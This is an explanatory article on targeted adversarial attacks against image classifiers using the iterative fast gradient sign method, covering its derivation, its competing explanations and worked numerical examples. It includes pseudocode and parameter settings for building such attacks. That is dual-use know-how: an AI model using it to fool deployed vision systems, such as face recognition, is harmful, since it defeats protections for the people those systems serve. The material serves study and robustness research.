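# Targeted adversarial images made with the iterative fast gradient sign method (I-FGSM), and the high confidence scores they produce

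## Image classifiers, their scores and adversarial examples

The iterative fast gradient sign method (I-FGSM) is an algorithm that slightly alters a digital image so that an image classifier gives it a wrong label. In the targeted form, the user picks the wrong label in advance. The algorithm then changes the pixels repeatedly by small amounts, keeping the total change within a fixed bound. To a human, the result usually looks like the original, perhaps with faint noise, but the classifier often gives the chosen label a score above 99%. The method dates from 2016, and researchers still use it as a baseline for newer attacks.

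### From pixels to a score

A computer stores a colour photograph as an array of numbers. Each pixel has three values, for red, green and blue, and each value is a whole number from 0 (none of that colour) to 255 (the maximum). *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a review of attacks on classifiers, uses test images of 299 by 299 pixels, so each image is a list of 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 numbers.

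Most software rescales these values before they reach the classifier. Some programs map them to the range from 0 to 1, while the code in TensorFlow's tutorial *Adversarial example using FGSM* maps them to the range from −1 to 1. The scale matters when comparing papers, because a change of 0.1 is about 26 steps out of 255 on the 0-to-1 scale but about 13 on the −1-to-1 scale.

The classifier is a function that takes the array and returns one raw score, called a logit, for each of its labels. ImageNet, the photo collection used in much of this research, has 1,000 labels in its usual version, so the classifier turns 268,203 numbers into 1,000. How it computes them depends on its weights, typically millions of numbers set during training.

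A logit can be any real number, positive or negative, and means little alone. The softmax function turns the whole set of logits into positive numbers that sum to 1. If $z_i$ is the logit for label $i$, then

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

*Linear Classifier* (2019) accordingly treats the logits as unnormalised log probabilities. The softmax output for a label, written as a percentage, is what papers on adversarial images call the classifier's confidence. (Whether a classifier is right nine times in ten when its confidence is 90% is a separate matter, known as calibration.)

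One more formula completes the picture. The cross-entropy loss for a label $y$ is minus the logarithm of that label's softmax output:

$$J(X, y) = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

Here $X$ is the image. The loss is close to zero when the classifier gives label $y$ nearly all the probability, and it grows without limit as $p_y$ approaches zero. Training consists of lowering this loss for the correct labels of many images.

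A lecture by Li, Johnson and Yeung (2017) gives an example of a classifier with three labels and scores of 3.2 for "cat", 5.1 for "car" and −1.7 for "frog". The softmax probabilities and the loss for these scores are as follows.

| Label | Logit $z$ | $e^z$ | Confidence | Cross-entropy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 3.2 | 24.53 | 13.0% | 2.04 |
| car | 5.1 | 164.02 | 86.9% | 0.14 |
| frog | −1.7 | 0.18 | 0.1% | 6.94 |

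The classifier's answer is "car", the label with the largest logit. That logit is only 1.9 higher than the one for "cat", but because of the exponential, the confidence for "car" is almost seven times as high. The percentages depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 10 to all three logits would not change them.

### The gradient with respect to the image

Training and I-FGSM both use the gradient of the loss, which is a list of slopes. Each slope is the rate at which the loss would change if one number increased slightly and the others stayed fixed. The two methods differ in which numbers they change.

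Training changes a classifier's weights and leaves the images fixed. The training program computes the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, then shifts the weight against its slope to reduce the loss. An attack on a trained classifier changes the image instead. According to TensorFlow, the model's parameters remain constant and the attacker takes the gradient with respect to the input image. This gradient has one slope for each of the image's 268,203 pixel values.

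A single multiplication shows how the training gradient differs from the image gradient. Suppose the network multiplies a pixel value $x$ by a weight $w$. The slope of the product $wx$ is $x$ with respect to the weight and $w$ with respect to the pixel. So the training gradient depends on the image, and the image gradient depends on the weights learned in training. In a deep network, backpropagation computes either gradient by applying the chain rule layer by layer, backwards from the loss. An attacker who has the weights can get the slopes for all 268,203 pixel values from one such pass, which takes about as much computation as a single training step on one image.

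To make the classifier drop the correct label, the attacker uses the slopes to move the pixels uphill on the loss for that label. *Targeted Manipulation* (2025), a paper on attacking share-price forecasts, contrasts the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which adds the sign of the gradient to the input, with training, which subtracts the gradient from the weights. To bring out a particular wrong label, the attacker moves the pixels downhill on the loss for the wrong label. This resembles training, except that the image changes to fit the label while the weights stay fixed.

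### Adversarial examples and kinds of attack

An adversarial example is an input that has been deliberately and slightly altered to make a model get it wrong. The perturbation is the pixel-by-pixel difference between the altered image and the original. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, call every image their methods produce an "adversarial image", including those the classifier still labels correctly. Wang and colleagues count only images that mislead the model, which is a more useful definition for measuring how often an attack works.

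A non-targeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it gives the target label, a specific wrong label that the attacker chose beforehand. *Adversarial Examples* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with face recognition, where a person who wants to avoid detection needs the system to mistake their face for anyone else's, but an impostor needs it to match a particular authorised user. If the classifier has only two labels, the two kinds of attack are the same because there is only one wrong label.

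When a classifier has more than two labels, a targeted attack is harder than a non-targeted one. Every successful targeted attack is also a successful non-targeted attack, but the reverse is not always true. On ImageNet, any of 999 wrong labels counts as success for a non-targeted attack, while a targeted attack must produce one specific label. According to *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (2026), a non-targeted attack has to lower the classifier's confidence in the correct label, whereas a targeted attack has to raise its confidence in the target label.

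Suppose the photograph given to the three-label classifier does show a car. A non-targeted attacker needs the logit for "cat" to overtake the logit for "car", which is 1.9 higher. An attacker who wants "frog" starts from a logit gap (the target label's logit minus the largest logit among the other labels) of −1.7 − 5.1 = −6.8. This attacker has to raise "frog" above "car" without letting "cat" end up highest.

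Non-targeted attacks tend to produce a wrong label that is similar to the correct one. Kurakin and colleagues point out that on ImageNet this can mean mistaking one breed of sled dog for another, an error few people would find alarming. They therefore also ran a targeted version of their attack, using as the target the label that the classifier rated least likely for the original image. This leads to mistakes such as labelling a dog as an airplane.

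Because targeted attacks are harder, Wang and colleagues allow them 300 iterations, compared with 10 for non-targeted attacks, when testing whether an adversarial example made on one model also fools others. But when Kurakin and colleagues tried their attacks on randomly chosen photographs, at the largest perturbation they used for this test, the classifier still gave the correct label to 28.4% of images after the non-targeted iterative attack and to only 1.0% after the least-likely-label attack. Each figure comes from a different set of about a hundred images, and the figures measure whether the classifier stopped giving the correct label, not whether it gave the target label. Still, aiming at a distant label looks like a good way to get rid of the correct one, even if hitting the target is the stricter test.

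Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model. The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines this as full knowledge of the system, including its training data, but for I-FGSM the architecture and weights are enough because they determine the gradient. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most submit images and see the model's answers. NIST uses the term gray-box for cases in between, such as when the attacker knows the architecture but not the weights.

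I-FGSM is a white-box method, and it rarely fails in that setting. In tests by Wang and colleagues, its non-targeted version fooled the model it was run on, a widely used network called ResNet-50, with 99.6% of the images. An attacker without access to a model can run I-FGSM on a different one, the source model, and hope that the resulting image also fools the first model, which researchers call transfer. The white-box assumption favors the attacker, but NIST gives the main reason for making it, which is to test a system against the worst case.

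### Where the method came from

People were evading machine-learning systems well before anyone did it with photographs. NIST's history mentions work from 2004 on getting past the simple linear classifiers in spam filters. In 2013, Battista Biggio's group and a group including Szegedy and Zaremba independently used gradients to build inputs that evade these systems. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) gave adversarial examples their name.

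Szegedy and colleagues posed a targeted problem from the start. Given an image $x$ and a target label $l$, they looked for the smallest perturbation $r$ such that the classifier gives $x + r$ the label $l$:

$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m$$

The vertical bars stand for the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of all squared changes. The last condition keeps each of the $m$ pixel values within the legal range. This problem generally can't be solved exactly for a deep network, so the group approximated the solution with L-BFGS, a standard optimisation routine. They tried it on AlexNet, which had won the 2012 ImageNet contest by a wide margin. One of their figures shows altered photographs that look just like the originals, all of which AlexNet labelled "ostrich". Over 64 examples, the average distortion was 0.0065 on a scale from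 0 to 1, or less than two steps out of 255.

The effect depends on the direction of the change to the image, not just its size. On one small network for handwritten digits, the same group needed an average distortion of 0.058 to reduce accuracy to zero. Random noise of almost twice that size, 0.1, caused no errors, because a randomly chosen direction is very unlikely to work.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) replaced the slow L-BFGS search with a single step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). FGSM computes the gradient once, keeps only its signs, and moves every pixel value up or down by the same small amount. In the paper's well-known demonstration, GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier from Google, labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After the FGSM step, it labelled the image "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. *Convolutional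 neural networks*, an overview for radiologists, reprints the picture and both figures.

The method Goodfellow and colleagues used on the panda image raises the loss for the correct label. It is therefore a non-targeted attack, and its formula does not specify "gibbon". *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) notes that the perturbation was too small to store in a standard 8-bit PNG, and KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* explains that the change was made to the 32-bit numbers that go into the network. Saving the altered image as an ordinary 8-bit file would have restored the original panda image.

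Goodfellow and colleagues also found high scores on handwritten digits, using a much larger perturbation than for the photograph. One of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues repeated the gradient-sign step with a small step size and, after each repetition, clipped the image so that no pixel value moved too far from the original. They changed each value by 1 at a time on the 0-to-255 scale, so their perturbations, unlike the panda's, could be stored in an ordinary image file. They called the procedure the "basic iterative method" (BIM). Much of the later literature calls it I-FGSM, and *Targeted Manipulation* states that the two names refer to the same algorithm. Step sizes and numbers of iterations vary from paper to paper under either name.

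In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues fixed the target label and made the perturbation as small as they could. With targeted I-FGSM, the attacker instead limits the size of the perturbation and raises the target label's confidence as high as possible within that limit, which can produce scores such as 99.99%. How can changes too small to notice produce a wrong label with a score near 100%, and what does that score mean?

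## One gradient-sign step towards a chosen label

I-FGSM repeats the FGSM step, and a single step is enough to show how changes too small to notice can greatly alter a classifier's scores.

### Deriving the step

Let $X$ be the image, $t$ the target label and $\delta$ the perturbation, with one entry $\delta_i$ for each pixel value. The attacker wants to make the loss $J(X+\delta, t)$ as small as possible, because a small loss for a label means high confidence in it. No pixel value may move by more than epsilon. For a deep network this problem is too hard to solve exactly, so FGSM replaces the loss with its linear approximation at the original image:

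$$J(X+\delta, t) \approx J(X, t) + \sum_i g_i \delta_i$$

Here $g_i$ is the slope of the loss with respect to pixel value $i$. The first term on the right is fixed. The second is a sum with one term per pixel value, and since the bound applies to each value separately, moving one of them less doesn't let another move further. The attacker can therefore minimise each term on its own. If $g_i$ is positive, the best move is to lower the pixel value by epsilon, and if $g_i$ is negative, to raise it by epsilon. Either way the term comes to $-\epsilon |g_i|$, so the best perturbation is

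$$\delta_i = -\epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(g_i)$$

and the approximate loss falls by $\epsilon \sum_i |g_i|$. A pixel value with a slope of 0.0001 moves just as far as one with a slope of 0.5, because even a tiny gain costs the attacker nothing. (A bound on the L2 norm leads to a different step, in which the steeper pixel values move further.)

To push the classifier away from the correct label instead, the attacker makes the loss for that label as large as possible, and the same reasoning gives a plus sign. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, give both forms:

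$$\text{non-targeted:} \quad X^{adv} = X + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_X J(X, y_{true}))$$

$$\text{targeted:} \quad X^{adv} = X - \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_X J(X, y_{target}))$$

The targeted and untargeted formulas differ in both the label and the sign. Both changes are needed, because a plus sign with the target label moves the image away from the target. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, describe the targeted form as one step of gradient descent to minimize the target loss within the bound. One step rarely reaches the minimum. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, stress that the method was designed to be fast, not to produce the best possible perturbation.

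The effect on the logits follows from the formula for the cross-entropy loss. Differentiating it gives

$$\nabla_X J(X, t) = \sum_{j \neq t} p_j \left( \nabla_X z_j - \nabla_X z_t \right)$$

so the targeted step tries to raise the target's logit relative to every other label, and each rival counts in proportion to its current confidence. Take the three-label classifier from the previous section, which gives "car" 86.9%, "cat" 13.0% and "frog" 0.1%. A step towards "frog" works mainly on the difference between "frog" and "car" (weight 0.869) and a little on the one between "frog" and "cat" (0.130). The non-targeted step away from "car" uses the same formula with $t$ set to "car" and the sign reversed. It goes almost entirely towards "cat", because "cat" has nearly all of the remaining probability. This is one reason why non-targeted attacks tend to end at a similar label.

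### Why many tiny changes add up

The simplest case is a linear model with two labels. The logit gap between the target and the other label is then a weighted sum of the pixel values, $\sum_i w_i x_i + b$, and the approximation of the gap is exact. The targeted step moves each pixel value by epsilon in the direction of its weight's sign, which raises the gap by

$$\epsilon \sum_i |w_i|$$

Goodfellow and colleagues write this as $\epsilon m n$, where $n$ is the number of inputs and $m$ is the average size of a weight. The effect on the gap grows in proportion to $n$, while the largest change to any pixel value stays at $\epsilon$.

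An invented example gives a sense of scale. Suppose a linear model takes 268,203 pixel values between 0 and 1, every weight is either +0.001 or −0.001, and epsilon is 16/255. Each pixel value then moves the gap by only 0.00006. But with the sign step all the contributions point the same way, and the total is

$$268{,}203 \times 0.001 \times \tfrac{16}{255} \approx 16.8$$

If a coin toss instead decides whether each pixel value goes up or down by 16/255, the contributions mostly cancel. The average change in the gap is zero, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{268{,}203} \times 0.001 \times 16/255$, or about 0.03. The sign step changes every pixel value by the same amount as this noise, but its effect on the gap is about 518 times the noise's typical effect. If the gap started at −6.8, as it did for "frog", the sign step would take it to about +10, while the noise would leave it at about −6.8.

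The next table keeps the invented weights and epsilon and changes only the number of inputs. The first two rows use the image sizes of two common test collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (tiny colour photographs).

| Image | Inputs | Shift from the sign step | Shift from random signs (one standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 × 28, grey | 784 | 0.05 | 0.002 |
| 32 × 32, colour | 3,072 | 0.19 | 0.003 |
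| 299 × 299, colour | 268,203 | 16.8 | 0.03 |

A real classifier for small images would have larger weights, so the rows can't be used to predict how easy each collection is to attack. Assuming equal weights also slightly overstates the sign step's advantage. If the weights followed a bell curve around zero, the ratio for the largest image would be about 413 instead of 518.

Goodfellow and colleagues tested the linear case on a logistic regression model that tells handwritten 3s from 7s. FGSM is exact for such a model, so no other perturbation within the bound increases the loss more. With an epsilon of a quarter of the pixel range, the model's error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. They also tried to protect a neural network by adding random noise of plus or minus epsilon to its training images. It still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM images, compared with 89.4% for the same kind of network trained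 without the noise. This small improvement fits the arithmetic for random signs, whose effects mostly cancel out.

### The linearity explanation

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that deep networks, though not linear, are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they behave too much like linear models. Early guesses had blamed extreme nonlinearity and overfitting. Designers favour near-linear behaviour because it makes training easier. The most common building block, the ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A network of ReLUs is exactly linear within each of a huge number of regions, and its slopes change only at the borders between them.

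Their main evidence was that a step derived from a linear approximation works at all. They also plotted the ten logits for one handwritten 4 as epsilon varied along the direction of the step, and the logits followed nearly straight segments. The image stayed misclassified over wide ranges of epsilon. A radial basis function network, whose units respond strongly only near a particular point, misclassified 55.4% of the altered digits, but its average confidence in those wrong answers was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on unaltered digits.

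In 2016 Carlini and Wagner wrote that the hypothesis "appears to be true". *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) gave it mathematical support, for networks with random weights and a single output whose sign is the label. For an input of $d$ numbers whose length as a vector is $\sqrt{d}$, the size of the output and the length of the gradient are both typically around 1. The gradient barely changes until the input has moved a distance comparable to $\sqrt{d}$, so a step of length around 1 is enough to flip the sign of the output. Leaving constants aside, that step is roughly 0.2% of the input's length when $d$ is 268,203. The step follows the gradient itself, not its sign. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021) proves similar local linearity for deeper networks.

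*Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) points out that such proofs help explain why FGSM finds adversarial examples so easily, whereas high-dimensional geometry alone can explain only why so many inputs lie close to one. However, all three papers concern networks with random weights, and training could make a network less linear.

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested the linearity explanation on trained networks, using an algorithm that finds every point on a line between two images at which a ReLU network changes slope. The line between an image and its FGSM counterpart crossed many linear regions, whereas the strictest form of the explanation requires both images to lie in the same one. In one set of tests on normally trained networks, this line crossed a median of 1.36 times as many regions per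 unit of distance as a line in a random direction. The gradient along the line differed from the gradient at the original image by more than 250% on average. Sotoudeh and Thakur conclude that the explanation's basic assumption is false. They also found that networks trained to resist attacks had up to five times fewer regions along such lines, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear.

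These measurements rule out the strict form, but they are weaker evidence against a looser one, in which the slopes at the original image only have to give a direction that keeps working for some distance. The change in the loss depends on the sum of the slopes along the path, and that sum can keep its sign even if most individual slopes are badly off. But the looser form explains less. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) notes that linearity has trouble explaining why iterative attacks succeed more often, which suggests that local nonlinearity matters too.

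### Features that predict well but that people do not use

The main rival explanation comes from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), in which Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argue that photographs contain faint patterns that predict the label but that people don't notice or use. They define a feature as any function that turns an image into a number. A feature is useful if that number correlates with the correct label, and non-robust if a small perturbation can reverse the correlation. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a classifier learns non-robust features as well as visible ones such as ears and tails. An attacker can then alter the non-robust features without changing what a person sees.

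The best-known experiment in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" uses targeted attacks. For every training image in CIFAR-10, which has ten labels, the researchers picked a target label at random and ran an iterative attack, bounded in the L2 norm, until an ordinary classifier gave the image that label. They then stored the altered image under the target label. To a person, the new training set looks full of mistakes, since a picture of a dog may carry the label "ship". Yet a new classifier trained only on this set labelled 63.3% of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for training on the original images.

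In a harsher version, every image of one class was given the same wrong label, so every dog, for instance, was labelled a frog. A classifier that relied on what a person can see in those images would do worse than chance, because those features now match the wrong label. The new classifier still got 43.7% right, so it must have learned something from the perturbations that also holds for ordinary photographs.

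Ilyas and colleagues also built a training set that kept mainly the features used by a classifier trained to resist attacks. Ordinary training on this set produced a classifier that was still right on 48.2% of test images under an attack with an L2 bound of 0.25, compared with 4.5% after ordinary training on the original images. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the weakness to the kind of model, but this experiment made the classifier much harder to fool by changing only the data.

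The explanations are compatible in other respects. In the invented linear model, the weighted sum of 268,203 pixel values could itself be a non-robust feature, made of many faint correlations that together predict the label and that a sign step can reverse. Linearity would then explain how far the step moves the gap, and the feature's usefulness would explain why training produced those weights. Ilyas and colleagues call local linearity insufficient, partly because less linear classifiers have not turned out to be harder to fool, but they do not call it wrong.

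Their experimental results have held up well. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) recounts how several research groups, some sceptical at first, replicated and extended the findings in the online journal *Distill*. The explanation is incomplete, though. Preetum Nakkiran, one of the commentators, built adversarial examples from which a new classifier learns nothing useful, and Ilyas and colleagues accept that adversarial examples can have other causes. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls examples of this kind "adversarial bugs" and proposes a test that uses a group of models to separate them from examples that exploit non-robust features.

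In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) say that no explanation of adversarial examples is widely accepted, and propose superposition as another. Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the directions for different features overlap and activating one feature slightly activates others. This interference stays small on ordinary images, but an attacker can activate many overlapping features a little, all in the direction that helps the target. These small effects add up as they do in the linear example, but across features inside the network instead of pixels.

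Gorton and Lewis studied small artificial networks that represented 100 features with only 20 units. They found that more superposition generally made a network easier to fool, and that training against attacks reduced superposition. In ResNet18, a real image classifier, they could test only the second effect, and only through an indirect measure. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects this account with that of Ilyas and colleagues. Its hypothesis, not yet confirmed, is that training against attacks removes non-robust features because they raise the loss under attack and interfere heavily with other features.

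### Where one large step goes wrong

FGSM computes the gradient once, at the original image, and uses it for the whole step. If the loss is smooth, doubling epsilon doubles the gain predicted by the linear approximation but roughly quadruples the leading error term. In a ReLU network, a longer step crosses more borders where the gradient changes.

Kurakin and colleagues tested single gradient-sign steps on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier. With non-targeted FGSM, the error rate stayed between about 63% and 69% as epsilon rose from 2 to 32 (on the 0 to 255 scale), although a linear model would predict a shift in output sixteen times as large at 32 as at 2. When they aimed a single step at the least likely label, the classifier kept the correct label for 27.2% of images at an epsilon of 8 and for slightly more, 29.5%, at 16.

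In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) moved a photograph of an anemone fish along the gradient in the direction that should make the correct label more probable. The classifier soon switched to a wrong label anyway, much sooner than when they moved the image in a random direction. They attribute this to the gradient changing sharply as the distortion grows.

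Such errors hardly matter in a non-targeted attack, because once the image has left the region of the correct label, outdated slopes can carry it to any other label. Liu and colleagues tested a variant of FGSM that follows the gradient instead of its sign, and the model they attacked labelled only 1% to 5% of the non-targeted images correctly. However, most of their one-step targeted images missed the target label, whatever the step size.

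They explain that this happens because changing epsilon only moves the image along a single line, which crosses the regions of few labels. For the anemone fish image, they mapped a plane containing one model's gradient direction and a random direction at right angles to it. None of the five classifiers gave more than 21 of the 1,000 ImageNet labels anywhere on that plane. This is only one plane for one image, but a target label absent from it could not be reached at any epsilon.

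A one-step targeted attack can miss its target label even when every logit is linear. The car photograph has logits of 3.2 for "cat", 5.1 for "car" and −1.7 for "frog". If each unit of movement along the step towards "frog" lowers "car" by 1, raises "cat" by 0.6 and raises "frog" by 0.5 (invented rates), the loss for "frog" falls at first. After two units, however, the logits are 4.4, 3.1 and −0.7, and the classifier outputs "cat". That would be a success for a non-targeted attack, but the targeted attack has failed, and a larger epsilon would not help because "cat" rises faster than "frog". Goodfellow and colleagues expected the risk of raising the wrong label's logit to grow with the number of labels.

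The original gradient gave "cat" a weight of only 0.13 because "car" was then the main competing label. At the new point, "cat" has a confidence of 78%, so a gradient computed there would give it a weight of 0.78 and push mainly against "cat".

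## Repeating the step: the I-FGSM algorithm

I-FGSM takes a small gradient-sign step, computes a new gradient at the altered image, and steps again. In the car photograph example, small steps would let the algorithm push harder against "cat" before "cat" overtook "car".

### The algorithm line by line

Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, report on a contest that Google Brain ran in 2017. They write the targeted algorithm as

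$$X^{adv}_0 = X, \quad X^{adv}_{N+1} = Clip_{X,\epsilon}\left\{ X^{adv}_N - \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_X J(X^{adv}_N, t)\right) \right\}$$

where $N$ counts the iterations, $\alpha$ is the step size and $t$ is the target label. As a program it looks like this:

```
Inputs: image X, target label t, classifier f,
        bound eps, step size alpha, number of iterations T

 1  low  = max(0,   X - eps)
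 2  high = min(255, X + eps)
 3  A = X
 4  repeat T times:
 5      z = f(A)
 6      loss = -z[t] + log(sum(exp(z)))
 7      g = gradient of loss with respect to A
 8      A = A - alpha * sign(g)
 9      A = min(high, max(low, A))
10  return A
```

Lines 1 and 2 compute the lower and upper limits for each pixel value. Line 3 starts from the unaltered image. Line 5 runs the classifier, including any rescaling of the pixel values, and line 6 computes the cross-entropy loss for the target label from the logits. The program never uses the correct label, so an attacker doesn't need to know it.

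Line 7 runs one backward pass through the network, and its result changes between iterations because the image changes. Line 8 subtracts alpha from every pixel value with a positive slope and adds it to every one with a negative slope.

Since line 8 uses only the signs of the gradient, the steps don't get shorter when the gradient does. As the confidence for the target label approaches 100%, its loss and the loss gradient both approach zero. Ordinary gradient descent with a fixed learning rate would then become very slow, but I-FGSM still moves each pixel value by the full alpha. In their contest report, Kurakin and colleagues say this is why the method makes rapid progress even with small gradients.

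Line 9 does the clipping. Kurakin and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2016, define it for each pixel value separately, with $X'$ as the value after the step:

$$Clip_{X,\epsilon}\{X'\} = \min\left\{255,\; X+\epsilon,\; \max\{0,\; X-\epsilon,\; X'\}\right\}$$

The inner part raises a value that has fallen too low, and the outer part lowers one that has risen too high. With an epsilon of 16, a pixel value of 120 can end anywhere from 104 to 136. Because pixel values must stay between 0 and 255, a value of 250 can only end from 234 to 255, and a value of 5 can only end from 0 to 21. The attacker therefore has a smaller range of values to use in very bright and very dark areas than in mid-tones.

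The algorithm always clips relative to the original image. If it clipped relative to the image from the previous iteration, each step would stay within the bound, but the steps could add up to a much larger change.

Each iteration needs one forward and one backward pass, so 20 iterations take roughly 20 times as much computation as FGSM. In the 2017 contest, the organisers' 20-iteration targeted attack took a median of 127 seconds per batch of 100 images, and their FGSM attack took 17 seconds. The targeted attack took only about 7.5 times as long, probably because each run also included loading the model and the images.

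### Two pixels worked by hand

An invented example with two pixel values and two labels shows what the repetition achieves. Let $u$ and $v$ be the changes to the two pixel values in units of epsilon, so that both must stay between −1 and 1. Suppose the logit gap between the target label and the other label is

$$-1 + 4u + 2v - 6uv$$

For the original image, $u$ and $v$ are zero and the gap is −1, which gives the target label a confidence of 27%. Raising either pixel value alone helps the target, but raising both hurts it because of the last term.

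The slopes of the gap are $4 - 6v$ for $u$ and $2 - 6u$ for $v$. With only two labels, lowering the target's loss always increases the gap, so each targeted step moves $u$ and $v$ in the directions given by the signs of their slopes. At the original image the slopes are 4 and 2, so FGSM increases both pixel values by the full epsilon, to (1, 1). The linear approximation predicts a gap of 5 there and a confidence of 99.3%, but the actual gap is −1, the same as at the original image.

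I-FGSM with a step size of a quarter of epsilon takes a different route:

| Step | $u$ | $v$ | Slope for $u$ | Slope for $v$ | Logit gap | Confidence for the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 | −1 | 26.9% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 53.1% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | −1 | 0.5 | 62.2% |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 2.5 | −2.5 | 1.375 | 79.8% |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 4 | −4 | 3 | 95.3% |
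| 5 | 1 | −0.25 | 5.5 | −4 | 4 | 98.2% |
| 6 | 1 | −0.5 | 7 | −4 | 5 | 99.3% |
| 7 | 1 | −0.75 | 8.5 | −4 | 6 | 99.8% |
| 8 | 1 | −1 | 10 | −4 | 7 | 99.9% |

The first two steps go in the same direction as FGSM. The slope for $v$ then turns negative, so the third step lowers $v$ while $u$ keeps rising. From the fifth step on, the slope for $u$ is still positive, but clipping holds $u$ at 1 and only $v$ moves. The loop ends at (1, −1), which has the largest gap within the bound. FGSM and I-FGSM both changed each pixel value by the full amount allowed by the same epsilon, and their results differ only in the direction of the second pixel's change.

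### Step size and number of iterations

Repetition doesn't help if the steps are too long. With a step size equal to epsilon, the first iteration in the example goes to (1, 1), where the slopes are −2 and −4. The second iteration lowers both values by epsilon, returning to (0, 0), and the loop then alternates between these two points forever, with a gap of −1 at each. In *WITCHcraft*, Chiang, Geiping and colleagues (2019) describe iterative FGSM methods that run from only one starting point as "highly sensitive to the choice of step size". They draw the step size at random instead, which gave better results on small images than a standard iterative attack while using no more computation.

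Very short steps waste computation, and with too few of them the image can't reach the edge of the bound. With their step size of 1, Kurakin and colleagues in 2016 set the number of iterations to

$$\min(\epsilon + 4,\; 1.25\,\epsilon)$$

This gives 5 iterations for an epsilon of 4, 10 for 8, 20 for 16 and 36 for 32. The two expressions are equal at 16. The second is smaller below that, and the first is smaller above it. The rule is a heuristic meant to let the image reach the edge of the bound while keeping the amount of computation manageable.

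The few extra iterations let a pixel value change direction. A value that starts with $w$ steps the wrong way needs $w$ more to return to its starting value, so it reaches the edge of the bound after $\epsilon + 2w$ steps. With an epsilon of 16 and 20 iterations, it can take two wrong steps and still reach the edge. It can't go to one edge and then to the opposite one, which would take 48 steps. In an illustration with an epsilon of 32, Kurakin and colleagues note that the iterative attacks did not always end on the edge of the bound.

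Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, describe another common choice: fix the number of iterations $T$ and set the step size to $\epsilon / T$. Since $T$ steps of this size add up to at most $\epsilon$, the program only has to clip to the legal pixel range, not to the bound. The drawback is that a pixel value reaches the bound only if it moves in the same direction at every step. In the two-pixel example, $u$ needs all $T$ steps to get to 1. By then $v$, which first rises and then falls, is no lower than −1/3. The final gap is therefore at most about 4.3, a confidence of 98.7%, however many iterations the attacker allows.

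The step size times the number of iterations, divided by epsilon, measures how much room the settings leave for changes of direction. At a ratio of 1, a pixel value can reach the edge of its allowed range only if every step moves it the same way. The table below compares four sets of settings. One is from a code example by the software company MathWorks, *Generate Untargeted and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Image Classification*, and another is from *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*, which attacks adversarial examples a second time to recover the correct label.

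| Source | Epsilon | Step size | Iterations | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurakin and colleagues, largest bound in their photo tests | 16 | 1 | 20 | 1.25 |
| Dong and colleagues, targeted test | 48 | 2.4 | 20 | 1 |
| MathWorks, targeted example | 5 | 0.2 | 25 | 1 |
| *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* | 0.3 | 0.05 | 10 | 1.67 |

The last row uses a different pixel scale, which doesn't affect the ratio. The MathWorks code clips the perturbation to epsilon after every iteration, but with these settings the perturbation can't exceed 5, so the clipping has no effect.

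Some attackers also replace the sign function. Kurakin and colleagues report that the winning entry in the targeted track of the 2017 contest divided the gradient by its standard deviation, rounded the result and limited it to the whole numbers from −2 to 2. Pixel values with steep slopes changed by twice the step size, and those with very shallow slopes did not change. The entry used 40 iterations for an epsilon below 8 and 20 otherwise.

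### Stopping early or running on

The program above always completes its $T$ iterations. An attacker could instead check the classifier's answer after each iteration and stop as soon as it is the target label. In the two-pixel example, that happens after one step, when the target's confidence is 53.1%. Continuing raises the confidence to 99.9% with the same image, classifier and epsilon. A very high score therefore depends partly on continuing after the attack has succeeded.

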